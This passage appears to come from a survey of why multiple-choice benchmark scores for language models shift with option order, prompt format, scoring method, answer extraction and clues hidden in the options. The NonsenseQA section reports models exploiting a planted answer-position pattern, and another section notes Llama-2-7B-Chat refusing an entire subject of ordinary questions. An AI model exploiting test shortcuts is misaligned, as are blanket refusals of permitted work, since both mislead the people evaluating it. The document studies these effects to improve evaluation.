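|---|---|---|---|---|
| electrical | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| solar | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| light | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The correction fixes two of the three errors. In the last rotation, the model's preference for A is stronger than the average prior, so it still answers "light". Its answer therefore still changes with the order of the options, although it now picks A less often.

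Ok and colleagues found the same pattern across their tests. On tests with at least three options, PriDe reduced the positional skew by about a third but left the flip rate almost unchanged, because about 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. As a check, they divided by the same prior with its letters mixed up, and the skew increased. The benefit therefore depends on using the model's actual letter preferences.

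PriDe applies one average letter prior to all questions. The flips would disappear entirely if each question had exactly the same letter prior in every order and PriDe used that prior. Ok and colleagues do not establish whether the remaining flips come from errors in the average, from preferences that vary by question, or from a failure of the assumption that letter and option preferences simply multiply.

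### Combining several orders

Another approach is to ask each question more than once and combine the results. The reversal product uses two runs, one with the options in their given order and one with the order reversed. It multiplies the model's two probabilities for each option and selects the option with the largest product.

In the first run of the radiator question, electrical is at A and heat is at B. Reversing the order puts solar at A and heat at C. If the model again gives 0.56 to A and 0.44 to heat, the product of heat's two probabilities is 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.19. Electrical and solar each get 0.56 in one run and almost nothing in the other, so their products are close to zero. Heat therefore has the highest product, although it came second in both runs.

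Reversing the order of the options removes some patterns of letter preference but not others. Reversal swaps A with D and B with C, so across the two orders each option receives the preferences for both letters in its pair. If a model's preference falls steadily from A to D, with values of 3, 1, −1 and −3 on a logarithmic scale, each pair sums to zero and the bias cancels. If the model prefers only A, with values of 3, −1, −1 and −1, A and D sum to 2 while B and C sum to −2, which leaves a preference for the outer positions. On four-option tests, about half of a typical model's letter preference remained after the reversal.

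Ok and colleagues compared the methods on tests with at least three options. Batch calibration is related to PriDe and divides by each letter's average probability. The range is the accuracy gap between positions, and a rank reversal is a pair of models whose order on a benchmark changes with the rotation. The changes in flip rate and skew are geometric averages.

| Method | Flip rate | Positional skew | Range (points) | Pairs with rank reversal | Accuracy (points) | Stable wrong answers (points) |
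|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Batch calibration | −3% | −39% | 8.2 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |
| Batch calibration, then reversal product | −43% | −46% | 4.6 | 10.5% | +2.9 | +6.8 |

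PriDe and the reversal product both cut the range roughly in half, but only the reversal product makes answers much more stable and reduces the number of rank reversals. Rank reversals matter if the benchmark is meant to rank models. Applying a prior correction and then the reversal product gives the narrowest range, but it does not reduce rank reversals any further than the reversal product alone.

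The reversal product raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order by 6.2 points (last column). The method brings out the option the model favours overall, which is sometimes wrong. On about 39% of the questions that stopped flipping, the model settled on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of these cases, it had already chosen that option most often across the orders.

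The model did not always lose credit by settling on a wrong option. It had already answered about two in five of these questions wrongly in every rotation, so it only stopped switching between wrong answers. It had answered the others correctly in at least one rotation and lost that credit. Whether it deserved the credit is debatable, since a model that picks the right option only when it is in position A may not know the answer.

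The evaluator can go further and take a majority vote, running each question in several orders and reporting the option the model chooses most often. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used such votes to improve accuracy. If the set of orders is fixed, a vote returns one answer per question, so the flip rate and the pooled standard deviation are zero by construction. A zero flip rate after voting is therefore not evidence that the model has become less sensitive to order.

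Voting also discards information. In the radiator example, the model chose A in every rotation, so heat, electrical, solar and light get one vote each and an arbitrary rule has to break the tie. Multiplying the probabilities would favour heat, which was a close second whenever it did not win. An evaluator who can see only the model's written answers can't do this.

It is unclear how much letter preference remains to be corrected in the best commercial models. Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models for one-letter answers to 535 MMLU questions. They compared how often two runs disagreed when the order stayed the same and when it changed:

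| Model | Same order | Different order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Changing the order of the options clearly added to the disagreement only for GPT-6 Luna, and a conservative test detected no uneven use of letters in any of the three models. For models like these, repeating each question may improve reliability more than estimating a model's prior preference for each letter.

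### Removing the letters

If letters cause part of the problem, an evaluator can leave them out. *ABCD: All Biases Come Disguised* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) puts an identical dash in front of every option and tells the model to end by repeating the text of its chosen option. A small second model then converts the response and the options into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the option most similar to the response counts as the answer. This method removes the need for symbol binding, works without access to the model's probabilities and, in one timing test, took only 3% longer than the letter format.

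Nowak and colleagues built NonsenseQA to show what the letter format allows. It has 1,000 questions with four options each. The questions and options are made of random words, and one option per question was marked correct at random, so a model should score about 25%.

They gave the models five solved examples before each question, then moved the correct answers in both the examples and the test questions to the same position, such as C. In the letter format, the 13 open-weight models they tested averaged 67% on these runs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged 95%, and its reasoning explicitly mentioned the answers in the examples. Other models followed the pattern without mentioning it. With the correct answers in random positions, scores were around 25%.

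NonsenseQA therefore tests whether a model will exploit a planted pattern. The results support Li and colleagues' suspicion that solved examples can add their own position bias. They do not show that ordinary benchmark scores are inflated by 40 points, because the solved examples in ordinary benchmarks rarely all have the same answer.

When dashes replaced the option letters and models had to answer with the option's full text, the average fell from 67% to 35%. Seven of the 13 models averaged 27–31%, close to chance, but gpt-oss-20b still averaged 54%. Asking for the text of the option helped more than replacing the letters, and doing both helped most. A model can still detect that the right answer is always third in the list, even without letters.

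Nowak and colleagues measured how much accuracy on real benchmarks varied as the correct answer moved between positions. Averaged over five benchmarks, their protocol cut this variance to about a third of its level in the letter format. Part of the reduction comes from blocking the pattern in the examples. On GPQA, where they left the examples unchanged, the variance fell to about half.

On MMLU-Pro, the protocol made no difference on average, and it increased the variation for some models. Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by 9 points in the letter format and by 19 with dashes. Nowak and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to position bias, which they say their protocol does not try to correct. But position bias can't be the whole explanation. With dashes, ten of the 13 models scored higher in the original order than with the correct answer at any single position. If only the position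 of the correct answer mattered, the original score should fall between the best and worst of those runs. Moving the answers must have lowered scores in some other way, perhaps by breaking up options listed in a logical order or by giving the models a set of examples with a misleading pattern.

The protocol also lowers some scores. With MMLU-Pro's options in their original order, the models scored an average of 2.5 points lower than in the letter format, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano scored 8.3 points lower. It is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from removing undeserved credit and how much from the extra work of copying out an option and matching it correctly.

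### Scores that require consistency

An evaluator can also give credit only for consistent answers, instead of correcting a model's answers. Gupta and colleagues did this with two orderings of the options. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, extended the idea to many versions of each question. They made 26 versions for MedQA, a set of five-option medical licensing questions, by shuffling the options, replacing a distractor with "none of the above", or pairing the correct answer with a single distractor.

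They then calculate the share of questions that a model gets right in every version and use it to adjust the ordinary score:

consistency index = 1 − (ordinary accuracy − share right in every version)

adjusted score = ordinary accuracy × consistency index

They call the adjusted score CoRA, for consistency-rebalanced accuracy. On MedQA the results were:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Right in every version | Consistency index | CoRA |
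|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| MedLlama3 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| BioMedical Llama3 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| BioMistral | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.28 |

MedLlama3 and BioMedical Llama3 scored about the same on the ordinary test, but BioMedical Llama3 was far more likely to answer every version of a question correctly.

CoRA is harder to interpret. BioMistral had a higher consistency index than MedLlama3, mainly because its accuracy was already so low that it could not fall much. A model that got everything wrong would have a perfect index of 1. The share of questions answered correctly in every version is easier to understand but very strict. If a model had a 99% chance of answering each version correctly, and its errors were independent, it would get all 26 right only 77% of the time. Cavalin and colleagues did not repeat identical prompts to allow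 for randomness, and most of their versions changed the options as well as their order, so the results do not isolate position bias.

Scores that measure agreement but not correctness have a different weakness. SCORE, which Nowak and colleagues also report, compares a model's answers to the same question across different option orders and averages how often they agree. Suppose a model knows none of the answers and only copies the pattern in the solved examples. On a four-option test, it gets every question right in the four runs with a planted pattern and every question wrong in the original order. Four of its five answers to each question agree, so six of the ten possible pairs match and its SCORE is 0.6. On most of the benchmarks, the letter format produced higher SCORE values than the dashes, even though its accuracy varied more.

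Requiring correct answers as well as consistency avoids rewarding stable mistakes, but it can't rule out every shortcut. If a model can recognise the right option without reading the question, for example from the option's wording, it can do so whatever order the options are in.

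## How much do the prompt format and the scoring method change the score?

Two organisations can give a model the same questions, with the options in the same order, and publish very different scores. Gu and colleagues collected published results on the Challenge set of ARC, a grade-school science test. Meta's Llama-3-8B scored 60.2% on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 78.6% in Meta's own results. Both organisations had shown the model 25 solved examples, but the leaderboard used the cloze format and Meta used the letter format. The choice of format also affects comparisons between models. Llama-3-8B was less than a point ahead of the older Llama-2-13B on the leaderboard, but 11 points ahead in Meta's figures.

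### Letters or cloze

Nearly every developer of large models used cloze scoring in 2022. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, argued that cloze scoring made models look worse than they were. They tested Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code, on 20 datasets. Compared with cloze scoring, the letter format raised its accuracy by an average of 8.3 points without solved examples, 12.2 points with one example and 9.7 points with as many as would fit in the prompt. They gave cloze scoring an advantage by using, for each dataset, whichever version of it did best on the test itself.

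Cloze scoring measures how probable the model rates an option's text, which depends on wording and formatting as well as on whether the option is correct. Robinson and colleagues give the example of a question that asks which quotation comes from *Macbeth*. The right line is in archaic English, so a model may assign it a lower probability than a wrong one in plainer English. To test this explanation, they randomly changed the capitalisation of the options. On three datasets, cloze accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points and letter-format accuracy by only 1.3. The largest gain from switching to the letter format in the main comparison, 44.3 points, was on a reading test whose options contain irregular spacing.

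GPT-3 itself usually did worse with letters. These are the results on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, with five solved examples:

| Model | Best cloze score | Letter format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4% | 41.4% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 83.0% |

The gap between the two models is 8 points in one format and nearly 42 in the other. GPT-3's letter score evidently understates how many of the questions it could answer, because it was poor at symbol binding (matching each answer to its letter).

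Small base models also have difficulty answering with letters. Gu and colleagues ran 15 base models on ARC-Challenge, and the eight weakest scored near chance with letters but above chance with cloze. They also tracked one Olmo model during training. Its MMLU score in the letter format stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze score was above chance well before then. A developer who watched only the letter score would have seen no progress for most of that time, then a sudden jump.

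The cloze format understates what strong models know. Llama-3-70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge when answering with letters and 69.0% with cloze. Gu and colleagues therefore designed OLMES, their evaluation standard, to run both formats and keep the better score.

The rule avoids the worst errors at both ends of the scale, but it makes models near the crossover hard to compare. Under OLMES, Llama-2-7B gets 54.2% on ARC-Challenge using cloze, and Llama-2-13B gets 67.3% using letters. In the published scores with 25 examples, the larger model leads by 6.3 points when both use cloze and by 13.9 when both use letters. Some of its lead under OLMES may come from being better at using letters rather than from knowing more science.

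### Which questions suit which format

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the formats on 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. Without solved examples, the average scores were:

| Benchmark | Task | Letter format | Cloze format |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 77.8% | 41.5% |
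| MMLU | Exam questions | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| OpenBookQA | Science facts and reasoning | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | Continuing a scene | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | Choosing a practical method | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | Filling a blank with one of two nouns | 58.1% | 65.6% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the split to the form of the questions. A question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense without the list of options, so it suits the letter format. HellaSwag suits cloze because its task, choosing the next part of a passage, is close to what a language model does in training.

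They conclude that these preferences belong to the tasks and hold across models. Their detailed results support a narrower claim. In the letter format without examples, 14 of the 22 models scored below 30% on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%. For some of them, a single solved example was enough to fix the problem:

| Model on HellaSwag | Letters, no examples | Letters, one example | Letters, five examples | Cloze, five examples |
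|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2% | 50.9% | 56.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 29.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 76.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Base | 25.2% | 74.6% | 81.6% | 82.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 86.3% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

Qwen3-8B-Base could clearly distinguish good continuations from bad ones, but it didn't give the matching letters in response to the bare prompt, which ended in "Completion:". Only one of the 22 models did better on HellaSwag with letters than with cloze when the prompt had no examples, but eight did when it had five. The advantage of cloze on this kind of task therefore depends a good deal on the model and the prompt.

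Lee and colleagues also trained a small classifier to pick a format for each question. It beat the better of the two formats by an average of 5.7 points on HellaSwag and 7.4 on PIQA. But the classifier receives the position of the correct option as part of its input, which could explain most of the gain. Llama-3.1-8B's 25.2% on HellaSwag is about what it would score by giving the same letter every time. If so, a classifier that knows the correct position can switch to the letter format whenever that letter happens to be right, and use cloze for everything else. The expected score would be

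78.5 + 0.25 × (100 − 78.5) = 83.9%

and the reported score is 83.6%. The same calculation for PIQA, which has two options, gives 90.6%, against a reported 91.0%. These gains are poor evidence that the models know more than either format reveals.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

First-token scoring uses the probabilities of the option letters at the start of the model's response and doesn't let the model finish. A base model that has seen five solved examples will probably start with a letter, but a model trained for conversation may start with "Sure, here is my answer". In that case, the letter probabilities can predict poorly which option the model would go on to choose.

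Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, a different team from the one behind MMLU-Pro, measured how often this happens. They asked six conversational models to reply with a single letter, recorded the most probable letter, and then let each model write its answer. To read the written answers to opinion questions, they trained a classifier, which was 99% accurate on responses held back from its training. For MMLU they used an existing classifier. On MMLU the results were:

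| Model | Questions with different answers | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

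The accuracy gaps are much smaller than the rates of disagreement. The first Mistral model's score changes by less than a point, although the two methods record different answers for 15% of the questions. Most of the gains and losses cancel out. First-token scoring may therefore be good enough for a total score but unsuitable for studying which questions a model gets wrong.

Refusals cause some of the disagreement. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused to answer every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written answers scored zero, while first-token scoring still assigned a letter to every question. On survey questions about public issues, where refusals were more common, the two methods gave different answers up to 66.2% of the time for this model.

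Sample answers in the prompt can also skew first-token scoring. When Wang and colleagues showed the expected layout with a dummy question whose answer was C, first-token scoring recorded C as Llama-2-70B-Chat's choice on about 85% of the survey questions. The figure was 32% when the prompt told the model to start with a letter but had no dummy question. Even with the dummy question, the model's written answers were spread more evenly, so the example mainly affected the first token.

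Written answers also tend to vary less than first-token answers. In Wang and colleagues' survey questions, this was true of five of the six models across ten option orders. *Look at the Text* (2024) found the same with other changes to the prompts. The exception was a Mistral model whose first-token and written answers already agreed and were about equally robust.

### Reading the answer from the text

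Letting the model write out a response creates another problem, because a program has to find the answer in it. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared extraction methods with human readers on responses from eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. One method used 18 text patterns similar to the "answer is" pattern in MMLU-Pro. It agreed with the human readers on 97.9% of responses when the prompt prescribed the form of the answer, 90.7% when the prompt left the form open, and 84.3% when models wrote a chain of thought. First-token scoring agreed with them on only 74.7% of responses when the prompt left the form open and included no solved examples.

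Evaluators therefore have to choose between a strict instruction, which makes the answer easy to find but may leave the model less room to reason, and a free response, which is harder to mark. Suppose a model reaches the right answer on 80% of questions, but the program can't read 10% of both its right and its wrong responses. If unreadable responses count as wrong, the score is 72%. If the program instead picks one of ten options at random, as MMLU-Pro's does, the score is about 73%. A developer could gain seven or eight points by improving the extraction rule or training the model to end its responses in the expected form, without changing what the model knows.

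Evaluators can use a second language model to extract the answers, which handles unusual wording better than fixed patterns do. But Molfese and colleagues found that such extractors often miss responses that contradict themselves, detecting only 1.9% of the contradictions in one case and 10.9% in another. If a response argues for iron (option B) but ends with "Answer: C", an extractor that returns C has followed the instructions, even though B may be closer to what the model worked out. Evaluators have to decide in advance which answer counts.

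### Changes in leaderboard rank

Changing the format can change how models rank because it affects some models' scores more than others. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, ran 11 open-weight models on MMLU under more than 20 conditions and found that models moved by up to eight places. Yi-6B, for example, ranked third in the standard letter format but seventh or eighth when they replaced A, B, C and D with rare symbols or switched to cloze.

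Some of the largest changes in rank came from putting every correct answer at the same letter, which exposes position bias. Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from tenth to second when the correct answer was always B. No real leaderboard arranges its answers this way, so the changes to the answer symbols and scoring method are more relevant to published rankings.

Other changes hardly affected the ranking of the models. Alzahrani and colleagues tried removing the subject's name from the instructions, ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", and using solved examples that were trivial, such as naming the capital of France, or from the wrong subject. Small differences in wording are therefore less of a concern for an evaluator than a different scoring method.

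Alzahrani and colleagues recommend a compromise called hybrid scoring. The prompt includes the full lettered list, as in the letter format, but the evaluator compares the probabilities of the options' text, adjusted for length. This reduced the models' bias towards particular options on both MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but accuracy was generally lower than with letters. They do not claim that the method makes rankings stable.

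Newer tests are still sensitive to prompt format. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested seven models on five benchmarks of questions about images, using 48 equivalent prompt formats. On one benchmark, LLaVA-OV ranked anywhere from first to near the bottom, depending on the format. On two others, the top model stayed the same but the models below it changed places. Failures to follow instructions did not explain the changes.

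### What persists in written answers

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and had them write out the answer letter. They altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. They added typos or stray spaces, put quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, added context such as an emotional phrase, or had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. A language model and human annotators checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8% of the cases they judged kept all the information needed to answer.

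For each kind of change, the table gives the drop from the original score to the score on the worst version, averaged over the six benchmarks:

| Model | Typos and spacing | Characters around the prompt | Extra context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 | 9.3% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5% | 6.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
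| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4% | 21.6% | 14.8% | 0.0% |

Each of these figures comes from the most harmful version, so they are closer to a worst case than to the difference a reader should expect between two evaluations. They still show a difference between sensitivity to formatting and sensitivity to typos. Quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt, which change only its formatting, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by more than 20 points but had little effect on the two commercial models. Typos, which damage the question itself, lowered every model's score by a similar amount. For a benchmark with clean text, the formatting result matters more, and it is fairly reassuring about stronger models.

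Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 0.4%, so rewording a benchmark could change the gap between them. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and the result may not hold at its stronger settings.

A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. The ranking counts as altered even if only two models with nearly equal scores trade places. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, without repeating the original prompt, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

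They try to separate sensitivity to the prompt from the difficulty of the questions. Scoring each answer as 1 or 0, they split the variance of a model's results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The variance within a question is zero if the model gets every version right or every version wrong, and is highest, at 0.25, if it gets half of them right. A model's brittleness score is the share of its total variance that comes from within questions. For some models, this score was as high as a half.

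The brittleness score can mislead when models differ in accuracy. Suppose model X always gets 90% of the questions right and gets the other 10% right in half of their versions. Its accuracy is 95%, its total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and its within-question variance is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so its brittleness score is 0.025 / 0.0475 = 53%. Model Y always gets 40% right, always gets 40% wrong, and gets the remaining 20% right in half of their versions. Its total variance is 0.25 and its within-question variance is 0.05, so its brittleness score is 20%. Model X's score is more than twice as high, even though its answers are inconsistent on half as many questions, because it has no questions that it always gets wrong and its total variance is therefore small.

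Having the model write out its answer removes some of the larger effects in this section. The evaluator no longer has to choose between letters and cloze, or infer an answer from the first token. Scores are still sensitive to wording, typos and the order of the options, and they depend more on the extraction rule and how refusals are treated.

### What a score report has to state

Some settings that affect the score are easy to miss. Most models treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens, so a script that scores the first token can look up the wrong one. OLMES puts a space before every option letter to prevent this. It also specifies five solved examples for each benchmark and balances how often each letter is correct in them. For MMLU, OLMES averages the scores for the 57 subjects, while Alzahrani and colleagues average over all 14,042 questions.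 The type of processor can also change an answer when two options have almost the same probability.

To make a score comparable with another, a report needs to give the following settings:

| Setting | Details to report | Relevant to written answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Benchmark version, any sampling, method of averaging | Yes |
| Model | Exact version, numerical precision, temperature, reasoning setting | Yes |
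| Prompt | Full text, including option symbols, spaces and line breaks | Yes |
| Solved examples | Number, text and correct letters | Yes |
| Option order | Original or shuffled, and how many orders | Yes |
| Probability scoring | First-token, cloze or hybrid, with any length correction | No |
| Answer extraction | Text patterns or extractor model, and the rule for contradictions | Yes |
| Missing answers | Treatment of refusals and unreadable or cut-off responses | Yes |
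| Repeats | Number of runs and the spread of their scores | Yes |

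## Can models find the correct option without seeing the question?

Even if two evaluators used all the same settings, their scores could be misleading, because a model may be able to find the correct option without seeing the question. The options in the question about the Earth's core were basalt, iron, magma and quartz. Someone who saw only these options might pick iron because it is the only metal, or might guess that the question was about the inside of the Earth and answer correctly that way.

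The choices-only test measures how often a model finds the correct option without seeing the question. The evaluator shows the model only the lettered options and asks which one is most likely to be correct. If the options contain no clues to the answer, accuracy should be close to chance.

### From language inference to multiple choice

The test grew out of research on natural language inference, a task in which a program decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier that was given only the hypotheses. On six of ten datasets, it did better than always choosing the most common label would have. On the largest dataset, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

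The clues came from how crowdworkers wrote the sentences. They saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and an easy way to write a contradiction is to add "not". *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) has an example in which the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and the contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." A classifier that has learned to associate "not" with contradictions can label this sentence correctly without seeing the premise.

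Such classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, were the first to show that large language models can do something similar with 5 to 25 solved examples in the prompt. They gave four open-weight models the options from ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag, and removed the stems from both the test items and the examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most common letter. The best result was 58.5%, for Llama-2-70B on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline.

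Humans wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model generated the wrong ones, so the two may differ in style. Balepur and colleagues trained T5-Large, a smaller and older model, on the options alone to find out what kind of clue the large models were using. It reached 72.1% on HellaSwag but stayed near the baseline on ARC, so the large models probably succeeded on ARC by using their knowledge of the world.

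One ARC question has the options glass bottle, metal can, plastic bottle and apple core. When the researchers asked Mixtral to guess the missing question, it wrote one about which item was most likely to be biodegradable, and then chose the apple core. The real question asked which would decay fastest. The researchers also checked 43 cases in which Llama-2-70B guessed a question that the options could answer and then chose the correct answer to the real question. In 42% of these cases, the guessed question had the same meaning as the real one.

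Newer models still score well above chance without the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) found this for all 12 models they tested in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, using 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC without the questions. On SuperGPQA, three models, including GPT-5 Mini, did about as well without the question as with it when they answered directly. Seeing the question helped them more when they could reason first.

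### How far a classifier can separate the options

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option from the options alone. Where a benchmark had no training questions, they trained on half of the test and measured accuracy on the other half. The last column below is corrected for blind guessing.

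| Benchmark | Chance | Classifier's accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Some clues are easy to see. In one MMLU-Pro biology question, the correct option lists six components of a cell, while most of the wrong ones list three. In a chemistry question about the entropy of an expanding gas, nine options end in the unit J/K and the correct one is just "0".

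These results show that something in the text of the options distinguishes the correct option from the wrong ones. The figures are minimums, since a better classifier might score higher. But the results don't show that a language model taking the test in the usual way uses the same clues. Qwen3-4B initially scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro without the questions. It gained the other 18 points after training on thousands of answered questions from the same benchmark, which a model under evaluation has not normally done.

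A model that can guess the answer from the options may not do so when it also has the question. On the entropy question, for example, Google's Gemma 3 27B saw the question and all ten options, but calculated the change for the gas and left out the surroundings. It got 2.88 J/K and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K. Choosing the odd one out would have given it the correct answer.

### Do models use these clues when they have the question?

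Subtracting choices-only accuracy from the ordinary score would not answer this, because a model may also know the answers to the questions it can guess. Clues in the options add to the score only where the model doesn't know the answer. If a model knows a fraction *p* of the answers, and finds the key from the options on a fraction *g* of the rest, then

score = p + (1 − p) × g

Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a ten-option test. If it guesses blindly on the rest, *g* is 10% and it scores 64%. If it could exploit the options as well as the classifier did on MMLU-Pro, *g* would be 41% and it would score 76%. That 12-point difference is close to a worst case, because it assumes that the model uses the options on every question it can't answer, and does so as well as a classifier trained for the purpose.

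A more direct test uses pairs of questions with the same options but different answers. Balepur and Rudinger built 820 such questions from six commonsense benchmarks for *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024). One pair has the options "the sun" and "rain". The first question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the second asks which of the two increases moisture. A model that ignores the question can get more than half of these right only by luck.

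Balepur and Rudinger ranked 12 open-weight models on the original benchmarks and again on the pairs. The rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the number of solved examples, so only three or four of the 66 pairs of models switched order. They conclude that none of the models owed its rank mainly to clues in the options. This is good evidence about the ranks but weaker evidence about the scores, because the ranking would have stayed the same if the clues had raised every model's score by ten points.

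*From Small to Large* (2026) found that the strongest current models could reconstruct about 25% of the hidden questions in medical benchmarks from their four options. On the questions the models could not reconstruct, their accuracy in the ordinary multiple-choice test was close to their overall score. The questions they could reconstruct therefore did little to raise that score, though other clues in the options could have raised it.

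Researchers also disagree about when choosing correctly without the question reveals a flaw in the benchmark. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that works out the missing question and answers it has done roughly what the test was meant to measure. They had three strong models choose an answer and guess the question from the options alone, then used GPT-5 to compare the guesses with the original. They counted a shortcut only when the models chose correctly but guessed a different question. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%.

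That reduction may be too large. By the same study's estimate, 47% of TruthfulQA is online word for word or nearly so, and a model that seems to infer a well-known question may partly remember it. The measure can also overstate the use of shortcuts, because it counts lucky guesses as shortcuts. It flagged 12% of MMLU questions, but random guessing would get 25% right, so that figure is little evidence of shortcuts in MMLU.

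### A judicial exam filtered with one model

One possible fix for questions that give away their answers is to remove them. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this on an exam for candidates to Ukraine's appellate courts. The state commission that selects judges published the whole question bank in July 2024, and he extracted 11,990 four-option questions with their official answers.

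One of them asks which acts a child under 14 may perform independently. The options, in translation, are:

- exercise property rights in the results of protected intellectual work
- dispose of a bank deposit made in the child's own name
- perform minor everyday transactions
- perform various everyday transactions

The third option is correct. "Minor" and "various" differ by only a few letters in Ukrainian, but the civil code uses the phrase "minor everyday transactions", so a reader who knows the code could recognise the correct option without seeing the question.

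Simple rules do poorly on this exam. Always choosing A scores 28.9%, and choosing the option with the most words scores 30.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 38.3% without seeing the questions, averaged over eight random orders of the options for each question. It got 3,517 questions wrong in all eight orders and 1,419 right in all eight, whereas random guessing would get about 0.2 questions right in all eight.

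Ovcharov tested whether Haiku was recognising sentences copied from statutes. He searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of every option. In 19.6% of questions, exactly one option had a match, and that option was correct 65.1% of the time, so the search alone answered 12.8% of all questions correctly. He concludes that Haiku relies on the plausibility of the options rather than on recognising quotations. But the 12.8% figure understates how useful the search is, because it counts every question without a unique match as wrong. Guessing at random on those questions would raise the score to about 33%, more than halfway from chance to Haiku's result. Better evidence for his conclusion is that Haiku and a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, were not clearly more accurate on questions whose correct option appeared word for word in a statute, but that check covered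 only about 200 questions.

He then removed every question that Haiku had answered correctly in at least five of the eight orders. Random guessing would do this on 2.7% of questions. Haiku scored 20.4% without the stems on the remaining 8,128 questions. This is below the 25% expected from random guessing because the filter tends to keep questions on which the option Haiku usually picks is wrong.

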